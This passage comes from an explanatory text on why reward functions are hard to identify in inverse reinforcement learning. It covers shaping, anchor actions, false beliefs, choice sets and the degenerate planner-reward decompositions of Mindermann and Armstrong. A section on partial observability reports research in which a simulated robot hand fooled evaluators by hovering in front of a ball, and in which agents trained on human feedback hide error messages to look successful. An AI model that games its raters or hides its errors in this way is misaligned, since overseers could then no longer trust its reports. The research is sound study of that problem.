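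The learned reward went wrong because the 9 was based on the old road. It is γ times the potential of the place where the trip used to end. A reward function can instead depend on where the person ends up, written R(s, a, s′). The shaping term is then γh(s′) − h(s), which is zero for a trip that starts and ends at home, so the error disappears. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that shaping in this form is safe under every transition law.

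However, the learner can't infer from behaviour that the bonus should be stored that way. While the road was open, no trip to the office ended at home, so the reward for that outcome had no effect on what the person did. The learner could set that reward to 0, 9 or a million and fit the observations equally well.

### How the ambiguity depends on the behaviour model

Skalse and Abate call this second kind of freedom S′-redistribution. It covers any change to R(s, a, s′) that leaves the average reward of each action the same, including any change to the reward for an outcome that never happens. For example, if a walk is equally likely to end in sun or rain, rewards of 10 for sun and 0 for rain lead to the same choices as the reverse.

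They then work out exactly which reward functions lead to the same behaviour under each common behaviour model, assuming the model is correct. They also study what happens when it isn't. The last two columns show whether all the rewards compatible with the behaviour agree within the environment where the learner watched the person.

| Behaviour model | What can differ between compatible rewards | Same best policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
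|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality, with ordinary Q values | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum entropy, with soft Q values | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal choice, with every best action observed | Anything that keeps the same actions best | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Optimal choice, with some best actions unobserved | More than that | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

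People who make mistakes are more informative than people who don't, provided the learner knows how those mistakes arise. How often someone picks a worse action indicates how much worse it is. A perfect chooser never picks it, so the learner gets only 30 inequalities from the policy instead of 30 free numbers.

Suppose the person always rests at home, and always heads straight back if they happen to be at the office. With the other rewards fixed at their true values, the reward for going to the office could be anything below 1.9, because the person also loses a step of rest on the way back. They might enjoy the trip almost twice as much as resting, or they might loathe it. In a larger problem, a learner in this position can identify the best action but may be unable to identify the second best, which it will need if the best one becomes unavailable.

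Observing more demonstrators can narrow the set of possible reward functions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) don't assume optimal choice, only that each demonstrator comes within a stated amount of the best possible result. Each demonstrator's behaviour rules out some reward functions, and the learner keeps those that remain. A new demonstrator is sure to shrink this set if they do enough that the others never did and fall short of the best result by a small enough amount. For example, if the earlier demonstrators covered 20 combinations of state and action and the new one spends half their time on other combinations, a shortfall below 0.5/20 = 0.025 is sufficient, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1.

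But as in Ng and Russell's method, a reward function that gives every action the same reward fits any behaviour, however many demonstrators there are. Kim and colleagues call such rewards "degenerate" and need further restrictions to avoid them.

### Small changes can be enough

Skalse and Abate proved that behaviour alone can't guarantee that a reward learned in one environment will be roughly right in a similar one, even when the change is much less drastic than a closed road. They measure how far apart two reward functions are in a given environment on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are as opposed as possible. For any observed policy and any change in the transition law, however slight, the rewards compatible with that policy include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1. This holds for all three standard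 behaviour models.

One example is a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who steps right is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. The other directions work similarly. One reward function gives 3 for landing directly to the right, −3 for landing directly to the left, and 0 for diagonals. Another gives −3 for landing directly to the right and 3 for landing on either right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, stepping right earns 1 on average under both. On a dry floor, steps never land diagonally, so the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left.

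In the office example, even a tiny change can matter. If one trip in a hundred now fails and leaves the person at home, the learned reward for each attempt is too high by 0.9 × 0.01 × h. With h = 10, the excess is only 0.09, and resting is still best. But the old observations don't limit h to 10. With h = 1,000, the excess is 9, and the learner would send the person out again.

Changing the discount factor has a similar effect, because the reward for entering the office and the later penalties for staying there no longer cancel out. With h = 10, a learner that plans with γ = 0.75 values going to the office and staying there at 6, and resting at 4. If h is above 100, a drop from 0.9 to 0.89 is enough to reverse the choice.

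These are worst cases, and a learner with a sensible prior may avoid them. Skalse and Abate note that if true rewards are usually simple or sparse, and the learner's prior favours such rewards, its estimate may be close to the truth with high probability. A preference for sparse rewards would work well here because the true function has a single non-zero entry and every other compatible function has more. But somebody could have the rewards in the "learned" column. They would love setting off for work, mildly dislike being there and hate coming home, and until the road closed they would act exactly like the first person. The sparse answer would be wrong for them. A learner can use a prior to make a good guess between these two people, but the guess rests on what people are usually like, not on anything this person did.

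Researchers infer a reward function instead of copying a policy so that the result still applies when conditions change. This is harder when different rewards produce the same behaviour, because a reward function that merely fits the old behaviour may transfer no better than a copied policy. Cao and colleagues compare the problem to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model of the old rules can't predict the effect of a new policy.

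### Anchoring the reward

We can supply the missing number for each state by fixing the reward of one action there, as the observer of the lunches did by setting the salad's reward to 0. Researchers call an action whose reward is fixed this way an anchor action. If there are ten states, one anchor action in each supplies the ten missing numbers and makes the reward function unique.

In the office example, suppose the anchors are the rewards for resting at home and staying at the office. If the researcher correctly sets them to 1 and 0, only the zero potential fits, and the learner recovers the true rewards. If the researcher instead sets the reward for staying at the office to −1, the only reward function that fits the anchors is the one in the "learned" column. The error of 1 in the reward for staying at the office then causes an error of 9 in the reward for going there.

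The error grows because the person can repeat the anchor action. If they stay in the same state while taking it, an error of e per step changes the potential by e/(1 − γ), which is 10e when γ = 0.9 and 100e when γ = 0.99. The anchor therefore has to be more exact when the person cares more about the future.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also accepts a known average reward over several actions in each state as the anchor, which is useful when people rarely take any one reference action. In medicine, for example, historical records of how patients fared could supply the average reward of standard care. This is better grounded than setting a reward to zero for convenience, but it assumes that the recorded outcome measures what the decision maker cares about.

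Once the method has found one reward function that fits the observed behaviour, researchers can try several plausible anchors with little extra computation, without solving the original problem again. If the machine would take the same action under all of them, the choice of anchor matters much less.

### Watching the same person somewhere else

The closed road caused the harm, but the learner could have discovered its error by continuing to watch. With the road closed, resting and trying to go both leave the person at home, so the two choices differ only in their immediate rewards. With β = 1, a person with the true rewards would rest 73% of the time, while a person with the "learned" rewards would rest 0.03% of the time. A few observations would therefore be enough to show that the "learned" rewards were wrong.

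Cao and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea. Suppose a learner knows the policies of two people with the same reward function, or of one person in two environments, and the transition laws or discount factors differ. Each environment has one unknown value per state, so 10 states give 20 unknowns. With four actions, the rewards must agree for all 40 combinations of state and action, which gives 40 equations. If the environments differ in the right ways, the solution is unique except for a constant. If no solution exists, the learner finds out that one of its assumptions is false, whereas it could use a wrong anchor without noticing.

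The environments do have to differ in the right ways. In the example with two places, closing the road from home to the office is enough. But if the person can also reach a gym from home, the learner finds out nothing about the potential at the gym from the closed road, because trips to the gym work as before, and it could still make the same mistake there. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in an easier-to-check form and extends it to three environments and to people who differ only in how much they discount the future.

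Two environments may also satisfy the condition but be nearly useless in practice. If the road fails on one trip in a hundred instead of closing, the difference that identifies h is multiplied by 0.009. An error of 0.1 in the estimated logarithm of the probability of going would then by itself shift the estimate of h by about 11, compared with about 0.1 when the road is fully closed. Cao and colleagues warn that estimates of policies and transition laws always contain some error, so two environments need to differ substantially to be of much use.

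In 2016, Amin and Singh proposed observing the demonstrator in a series of suitably chosen environments. According to Cao and colleagues, if the reward depends only on the state, this method identifies it up to its scale and an added constant. The scale stays unknown because the demonstrator chooses optimally, without the noise that would show how much each difference in reward matters.

A deadline can also help the learner distinguish between these rewards. If the person knows that everything ends after the next step and nothing afterwards matters to them, their last choice depends only on immediate rewards. With two steps left, the choice also depends on where the first step leads, and so on for longer horizons. Cao and colleagues show that a learner can use the way behaviour changes as the end approaches to identify the whole reward function up to a constant, if the person can reach every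 state and has sufficiently varied routes. But the learner has to know what the end itself is worth to the person. Otherwise, the same ambiguity returns at the final step.

All these results assume that the rewards stay the same while the circumstances change. This is reasonable for a road closure that lasts a morning, but less so for comparisons between different people, or between the same person at 25 and at 60. Circumstances may differ most across long gaps like that.

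### Questions that every compatible reward answers alike

Sometimes the learner doesn't need to find the true reward function. Shaping lowers the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so it doesn't change the difference in value between two policies. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) uses this to compare policies without choosing an anchor. It takes the logarithm of each observed action probability as that action's reward, which is the formula from Cao and colleagues with β = 1 and V = 0 in every state.

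This reward is absurd as a description of a person, because it makes whatever they usually do rewarding in itself, but it gives the right comparisons. Under the maximum-entropy model with β = 1, the person in the office example rests 84% of the time when at home and stays 33% of the time when at the office. The log-probabilities are −0.17 for resting, −1.86 for going to the office and −1.09 for staying there. Resting forever is then worth −1.7, and going to the office and staying there is worth −11.7. The true values are 10 and 0, so the difference is 10 in both cases.

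A machine that acts in the environment where it watched the person therefore needs only the copied policy, the transition probabilities and a correct behaviour model to rank all its possible plans correctly. With these, it can even find a better policy than the person's own if the 16% of trips to the office were slips.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that the same holds when somebody removes options, such as a product on a platform or a treatment on a menu. Every compatible reward function predicts the same new behaviour and the same gain or loss compared with the old behaviour. Economists, including Kalouptsidi and colleagues in 2021, have also studied such questions. Compatible reward functions generally give different predictions when the transition law or the discount factor changes.

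How the road closes therefore matters. If a barrier at the front door removes "go to the office" as an option, all the compatible rewards give the same answer about what the person will do and what they lose. If the person can still set out but ends up back at home, the rewards give different answers. Under the true reward, resting forever is worth 10 more than setting out forever. The difference is 16.9 if the logarithms of the action probabilities are used as the reward, and −80 under the reward function with h = 10.

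## Beliefs and options the observer cannot see

When the road to the office closes, a learner can correct a wrong estimate of a person's rewards by watching what the person does next, but only if the person knows about the closure. Someone who hasn't heard will behave as before. In the office example, under the maximum-entropy model, they will still rest 84% of the time when at home. A learner that assumes they know about the closure will treat this as a direct comparison of immediate rewards and infer that resting is worth 1.7 more than setting out, when the true difference is 1.

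People's actions depend on what they want, what they expect each action to lead to, and which actions they have thought of. The learner cannot see those expectations or the options the person considered. In the Bellman equations so far, the transition probabilities T described both what really happens and what the person expects to happen. If the person may be mistaken, their expectations need a separate set of probabilities. With 10 states and 4 actions, that adds 360 unknown numbers, nine for each of the 40 combinations of state and action. The policy still provides only 30 known quantities.

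### The salad that might be spoiled

Suppose the pastry is worth 0 to the canteen worker, a fresh salad is worth x and a spoiled one is worth −10. The worker can't tell the salads apart at the counter, and thinks that any given salad is spoiled with probability q. Taking the salad is then worth (1 − q)x − 10q on average. With β = 1, a record of 80 pastries and 20 salads implies that this average is 1.39 below the value of the pastry:

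(1 − q)x − 10q = −1.39

The observer can solve this for x only after choosing a value for q.

| Worker's belief that the salad is spoiled (q) | Inferred value of a fresh salad (x) | Predicted share of salads if the canteen guarantees freshness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.39 | 20% |
| 10% | −0.43 | 39% |
| 30% | +2.31 | 91% |

All three rows fit the record exactly. The worker prefers the pastry to a fresh salad if q is below about 14% and the fresh salad if q is higher, so which preference the observer should infer depends on a belief that nobody observed. Observing more lunches would provide no information about q.

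The difference matters to a canteen that wants to please the worker. If q is 0, it can stop serving salad and the worker will lose little. If q is 30%, the worker would love a salad they could trust, so the canteen should put a date on the box.

### What economists assume about beliefs

Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from choices made under uncertainty. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) illustrates it with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people value fairness.

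Manski imagines two kinds of proposer. The self-interested kind cares only about their own money, while the fair-minded kind tries to maximise the product of the two players' payoffs. Each may hold one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. If they have $100 to divide, their best offers are:

| Believed chance that the other player accepts | Self-interested proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
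|---|---|---|
| 50% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| 0% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 0% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six proposers offer an even split, including two who don't care about fairness. An experimenter who sees a $50 offer therefore can't tell which kind of proposer made it.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The researcher can then estimate those probabilities from data and infer only the preferences. For example, if 2% of the canteen's salads are spoiled, the researcher sets q to 0.02 and concludes that a fresh salad is worth −1.21. This estimate is sensible for a worker who has eaten there for years, but not for one who fell ill after their second salad.

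Manski finds it implausible in general to assume that people know their own prospects, because they face the same difficulties in forming expectations as the economists who study them. Labour economists disagree about how much education raises earnings, so it is unlikely that every teenager knows. Wrong assumptions about beliefs can also hide a preference completely. Suppose college would raise one student's yearly income by $50,000 and another's by $10,000, but both expect the average gain of $30,000 and are equally likely to enrol. A researcher who assumes that both students know their own returns will find that a fivefold difference has no effect on enrolment, and may conclude that students don't care about money. Manski proposes asking people to state their expectations as probabilities.

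IRL researchers often make the same assumption without stating it. Rawat and Rust point out that "model-free" methods, which learn from recorded outcomes without estimating transition probabilities, implicitly assume rational expectations. These methods use what happened after each action in place of what the person expected to happen.

An observer can also try to measure beliefs through bets, but choices between bets also depend on how much the person values the money in each outcome. If someone is indifferent between winning €10 if it rains tomorrow and winning €10 if it stays dry, they seem to think the chance of rain is 50%. The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of decision on this kind of reasoning in 1954. But the same indifference fits someone who thinks the chance of rain is one in three and values the money twice as much on a wet day, when they would spend it on a taxi.

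Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. As Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, a person's choices depend only on each event's probability multiplied by the value of what they get if it happens. If p(e) is the person's probability for event e and u(e) is that value, then for any other probability p′(e) above zero,

p(e) u(e) = p′(e) × [p(e) / p′(e)] u(e)

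An observer can therefore replace the person's beliefs with almost any others and adjust the values to compensate. The worker who sees a 30% chance of spoilage and values fresh and spoiled salads at 2.31 and −10 behaves exactly like one who sees a 10% chance and values them at about 1.8 and −30. Savage's theory gets a unique answer by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. That assumption is often reasonable for small sums of money, but the observer can't confirm it from the choices.

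Baccelli argues that beliefs are easier to recover from people who depart from expected utility, the rule of weighting each outcome's value by its probability. This disputes what Baccelli describes as the prevailing view, that choices can reveal beliefs only when people can influence the event they are betting on. The argument is of little use for the IRL methods described so far, since they all assume that people calculate expected values.

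### Tennis players with a known goal

If the observer already knows the reward, they can instead infer beliefs from actions. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis, where we can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied whether top players served to the receiver's left, right or body. They estimated how often each serve succeeded in each situation, then calculated which serves would have given the best chance of winning the game.

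The players could have done much better. Rafael Nadal won 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic, and the calculated strategy would have raised this to 91.5% if Djokovic had kept playing the same way. A real opponent would eventually notice and adapt, so this is more a measure of missed opportunities than advice to players. Small advantages on single points add up, so a server who goes from winning 50% of points to 55% goes from winning 50% of games to 62.3%.

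Anderson and colleagues then looked for beliefs about each serve that would explain the players' choices. They concluded that the players were responding almost optimally to wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths and weaknesses. A learner that assumed rational expectations would have had to infer from the same serves that the players wanted something other than to win.

However, even in a sport with a scoreboard, the inferred beliefs depended on exactly which goal the researchers assumed. When they assumed that servers maximise their chance of winning the whole game, the servers' choices implied beliefs that were too pessimistic compared with the match records, and the researchers nearly always rejected that model. Assuming that servers try to win the current point gave the best fit in most cases. The two goals often lead to the same serve, but they can differ when one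 serve affects the success of the next.

### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

When neither is known, a learner can treat the person's beliefs as another unknown and infer them along with the reward function. If b stands for the beliefs, Bayes' rule becomes

P(R, b | D) ∝ P(D | R, b) P(R) P(b)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner now has to solve the forward problem for each combination of rewards and beliefs.

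For a single repeated choice like lunch, this mainly makes the learner's uncertainty more accurate. Suppose the learner gives equal prior probability to q = 0 and q = 30%, and expects the value of a fresh salad to be near 0, with a standard deviation of 2. After any very large number of lunches in the same proportions, it will assign about 52% probability to the worker disliking salad and 48% to the worker liking it but not trusting it, with the split determined entirely by the priors.

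Sequences of actions can be more informative than single actions. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) modelled people who plan with false beliefs or fail to stick to their plans, then inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together. Their examples include choosing a restaurant when some may be closed. Someone who walks past a noodle shop to buy a doughnut may prefer doughnuts, or may think the noodle shop is closed. But if they walk up to the noodle shop, find it shut and turn back, the detour suggests that they wanted noodles and expected the shop to be open. Evans and colleagues also asked volunteers to explain such choices. Like the model, the volunteers attributed some of them to false beliefs and other departures from optimal choice.

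*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) applied the idea to people operating a device they misunderstand. If a drone's controls were reversed, a beginner who wanted to fly left would push the stick left and send the drone right. A learner that knew the real controls and assumed the pilot did too would infer that the pilot wanted to go right.

Reddy and colleagues gave people tasks with known goals and used their actions to estimate how they thought the device they were controlling worked. The learner could then use that estimate to interpret their actions on tasks where it didn't know the goal. It could also help them control the device by replacing each action with the one whose real effect was closest to what the user expected. In a study of 12 people, this assistance improved performance in a spacecraft-landing game.

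As in the tennis study, the inference relied heavily on knowing the person's goals. The method also assumes that the person carries the same misunderstanding from one task to the next. That is likely over a few minutes with an unfamiliar game, but over months people will learn how the controls work.

### Feedback from someone who can't see everything

False beliefs also affect feedback, where a person judges what a machine has done. In one early experiment, evaluators rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered between the camera and the ball. Evaluators who thought it had grasped the ball rated the attempt highly, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

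Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when evaluators see only part of what an AI agent does. Suppose an agent is installing software and can hide the error messages. If the evaluator sees a clean log and believes the installation worked, hiding the errors will earn a better rating than showing them. Lang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, standard training from human feedback produces agents that make their work look better than it is. It can also produce agents that spend effort displaying success when the evaluator would have preferred them to get on with the job.

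If the learner knows what the evaluator can see and what the evaluator believes as a result, the feedback determines the rewards up to an added constant in some cases. In others, different rewards still explain the feedback equally well.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) developed this into a more general method. The earlier work described a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which no evaluator could hold in mind. The 2025 paper instead describes it as a list of features, with a number for how strongly the evaluator thinks each one is present. The score the evaluator gives is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values that feature. A learner given the evaluator's belief that the ball was in the hand can attribute the high score to grasping instead of hovering.

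Suppose an evaluator values two features, a successful grasp and an undamaged ball, and gives 5 points to every video in which they believe both are present. The learner can infer only that the two values add up to 5. If the evaluator then gives 2 points to a video in which they believe the hand missed and the ball is undamaged, the learner can work out that the undamaged ball is worth 2 and the grasp 3. The learner can recover the evaluator's values for everything the robot might do if the beliefs vary enough across the videos to separate every combination of features that can really occur. The beliefs need not be true, but the learner must know what they are.

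In practice, nobody has a list of the features an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model is enough if it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and if the feedback still distinguishes between the possible sets of values. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, though this is a preliminary proposal without experiments. Those representations would need to contain both the evaluator's mistaken picture of events and the correct one.

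### World models that agree until something changes

Even someone with perfectly accurate beliefs about a familiar situation can be unpredictable in a new one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this for an AI system whose decisions people observe, and the same reasoning applies to a machine observing a person.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. For the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. For the other 60%, each treatment works a third of the time. The AI has learned these success rates exactly and picks whichever treatment it expects to work better. The observer knows all this and sees every result.

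Now all the patients start taking a second drug that brings their blood pressure to the level the 40% already had. The AI's choice depends on whether the earlier results were due to blood pressure itself or to some hidden way in which those patients differed, such as fitness. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models, meaning accounts of what causes what, that both fit everything the observer has seen. Under the first, treatment 1 would now succeed 80% of the time and treatment 0 only 20%. Under the second, treatment 1 would succeed 40% of the time and treatment 0 80%. The better treatment differs between the two models, and the AI's past behaviour doesn't show which one it has learned.

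The observer can still put limits on the AI's preference. The drug changes nothing for the 40% who already had that blood pressure, so treatment 1 will still work for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at this blood pressure. The AI's estimate of the success rate across all patients must therefore lie between 40% and 100% for treatment 1, and between 20% and 80% for treatment 0. Its estimate of treatment 1's advantage could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. This range is narrower than the −100 to +100 possible without observations, but it doesn't rule out either choice.

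The observer could predict the AI's choice if more patients had already had this blood pressure. If 90% had, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would succeed at least 90% of the time and treatment 0 at most 55%, so the AI would be certain to choose treatment 1. In this example, the observer can predict the choice whenever the share of such patients is above two-thirds. Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching the AI in several environments can narrow the range. But if the observer and the AI know only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

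Value learning is harder than this, because the observer usually doesn't see how much the person values each result. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has its own idea of which patients are healthy. When the medical test indicates that a patient is healthy, the AI is at least 90% likely to agree. The lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 then falls from −40 to −64 points, and the limit for treatment 0 falls from −80 to −82. If nothing connects the AI's idea of health to the test, both limits fall to −100 and the observations no longer restrict the AI's choice.

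### Options a person never considered

People also don't choose options that they haven't noticed or that aren't available. Suppose the canteen's salad sold out before the worker arrived on 75 of the 100 days, and the worker took it on 20 of the other 25. Only those 25 days involved a choice, and the odds of 20 to 5 imply that the salad is worth 1.39 more than the pastry. An observer who assumes that both dishes were always on offer would count 20 salads against 80 pastries and conclude that the salad is worth 1.39 less.

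Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied which mistakes about a person's choice set, the options the person actually chooses from, are most harmful. In their introductory example, a shop sells two packets of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one with flashy packaging. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

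In experiments by Freedman and colleagues, a simulated person chose a route across a 20-by-20 grid with lava on some squares. The learner had to infer how the person felt about lava and about the time the route took. The person picked the best route from one randomly generated set, but the learner assumed the person had chosen from a different set. Freedman and colleagues compared this learner's plan with that of a learner that knew the correct set, and measured the loss by the person's true rewards. A negative loss means the wrong assumption happened to help. In the table, the "best route" is the best one in either set.

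| Was the best route open to the person? | The learner's mistake | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out routes that the person considered | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added routes that the person didn't consider | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Added routes that the person didn't consider | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The mistakes in the first two rows do no harm on average because the losses and gains cancel out. When the person would pick the same route from either set, swapping the person's set with the learner's turns any loss into an equal gain. A particular learner can still do badly, since losses and gains in those rows were often much larger than 0.04.

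The last row is far worse because the person's choice can be the worst route in the learner's set. In one case, the person had only two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner's set left out the rejected route but included several that were shorter and had less lava than the chosen one, so the learner concluded that the person preferred long routes through lava. Such complete reversals were rare. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, and one of the 24 trials, with a loss of 24.7, accounts for half of the average in the last row.

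These were random sets on small grids, so the averages are poor estimates of how often real people's oversights would cause problems. In a separate test with a more realistic bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the learner also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That one difference produced a loss of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming too many options. A larger set is more likely to include the options the person rejected, which show what the person was trying to avoid. But this helps only if the person rejected something. The shopper noticed just one packet of peanuts, so adding more packets to the learner's set would only strengthen its inference that the shopper likes to overpay.

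## Inferring values when the person's rationality is unknown

The shopper who overpaid for peanuts missed an option but chose sensibly from what they saw. A learner that finds out what such a person believed and considered can correct its estimate, because it still has a model of how their wants lead to actions. If the learner doesn't know how well the person pursues their goals, it has to infer both the planner and the reward function from a single policy.

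*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work, but a student who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later could have behaved the same way. Boltzmann rationality can't correct for the student's misjudgement because it allows only for random errors, not systematic ones.

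### The easy goal inference problem

More data may not be enough. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The machine has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this problem "easy" because it leaves out every practical obstacle, but he considered it wide open.

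To do better than the person, the machine has to identify which entries in the table are mistakes. Predictive accuracy can't help with this, because a model that predicts the person perfectly also reproduces all their mistakes. This is why Christiano calls the model of people's errors "the main affair".

Christiano accepts that a crude error model is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but doubts that it would be for designing a city or running a company. The question of what a person values may not even have a good answer. If someone found a principled way to say what the human brain optimises, the result would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what someone trying to help people wants to know.

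Christiano presented this as an unsolved problem and did not claim to prove it unsolvable. Mindermann and Armstrong later proved that it can't be solved from the table without further assumptions.

### Three explanations that fit any policy

In Mindermann and Armstrong's setting, the machine is given the environment and the person's whole policy π, which assigns one action to each state, so watching the person further would add no information. The machine has to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. Rewards lie between −1 and 1.

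Suppose the canteen worker's 20 salads all fell on Fridays. The policy is then to take the pastry from Monday to Thursday and the salad on Friday. Three odd explanations fit it perfectly, and the same constructions work for any other policy:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What a machine maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Follows the usual routine whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
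| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the routine, 0 for departing from it | Keep the worker to the routine |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the routine, 0 for departing from it | Serve salad from Monday to Thursday and pastries on Friday |

The greedy explanation treats everything the worker does as exactly what they want, and the anti-greedy one treats every lunch as a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong call such explanations degenerate.

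The existence of the indifferent planner also implies a more general theorem. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy regardless. Watching the worker therefore can't show whether they love pastries, hate them, or care only about the colour of the tray.

Watching the same person in a new environment, as with the closed road, can often separate several rewards that fit when the planner is known, but it doesn't help when the planner is unknown. The policy already includes what the person would do if the road closed, and all the explanations reproduce that policy. The policy also includes speech, so if the worker sighs on Tuesday and says "I should have had the salad", the indifferent planner produces both as part of the routine.

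In terms of Bayes' rule, the learner needs to know how probable the policy is under each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all possible planners. P(p) is the probability that the person has planner p, and the sum can't be calculated without it. Mindermann and Armstrong compare this requirement with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an additional assumption.

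### How much a machine could lose

The machine might try to find a cautious policy that does reasonably well whatever the person wants. Regret measures how far it falls short. If V*_R is the value of the best policy under R, and V^π_R is the value of the machine's own policy π, then

Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R

Let M be the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Every policy the machine might choose has a regret of at least M/2 under some reward function.

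This is because the possible reward functions come in opposite pairs, R and −R, which rank the policies in opposite orders. If the best policy under R beats the worst by M, a machine whose policy is closer in value to the worst loses at least M/2 under R, and one whose policy is closer to the best loses at least M/2 under −R. At the canteen, a machine choosing the worker's lunch could lose up to 2, by serving a dish worth −1 when the other was worth 1. Tossing a coin would lose 1 on average with those values, whichever dish is better, and no other strategy has a smaller worst-case average loss.

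Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017 for machines with corrupted reward signals. A peer reviewer of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper saw little new in it and advised them to focus on their argument about simplicity instead. The bound is also less alarming than it sounds, because it counts absurd reward functions as much as plausible ones. Similar theorems hold for machine learning in general, where no method can beat the others on every conceivable problem. Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by giving simple explanations a higher prior probability, which works well in practice, but Mindermann and Armstrong argue, surprisingly, that it doesn't work when the person's rationality is unknown.

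### Why Occam's razor doesn't help

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Mindermann and Armstrong make this exact with Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

Any explanation that fits also contains the policy, because a program that has the planner and the reward function needs only a short instruction to apply one to the other. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation:

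K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

In the other direction, a program that has the policy can build each degenerate explanation with a few more lines. For the indifferent one, it adds a planner that returns the policy and a reward function that is always zero. For the greedy one, it adds a search for the highest immediate reward and a rule that gives 1 for whatever the policy would do. The anti-greedy one also needs two minus signs. So for any explanation (p, R) that fits, including the simplest,

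K(degenerate explanation) ≤ K(p, R) + another small constant

The degenerate explanations are therefore always among the simplest, however complicated the person is.

Even if the machine somehow ruled out all three, it would still have trouble with the sign of the reward. Suppose it found the explanation that people would endorse, with planner p and reward function R. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

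−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The negated explanation describes the person as wanting the opposite of what they really want and being very bad at getting it. It makes exactly the same predictions as the true explanation and is only slightly longer. A machine that accepted it would try to bring about what the person most wants to avoid.

Even a slightly longer explanation can be much less probable, though. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit, so 20 more bits make it about a million times less probable. The theorem shows only that a reward function and its negative give explanations of similar length, so one could still be far more probable than the other. Details of the programming language could decide which is shorter. For instance, engineers often write a problem as a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise, and a language built around that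 habit might make the negated explanation the shorter one.

In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong look at other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy planner also needs to run the policy only once if it can read the reward function's code and recognise what that code does. Otherwise it has to check the reward of every action, and each check means running the policy again.

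Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, since the greedy explanation has a trivial planner and the indifferent one has a trivial reward function. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations. But a mixture that uses the indifferent explanation in some states and the greedy one in the rest could still meet this requirement, and Mindermann and Armstrong see no reason to think a sensible explanation would be simpler than this mixture.

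### What the theorems leave open

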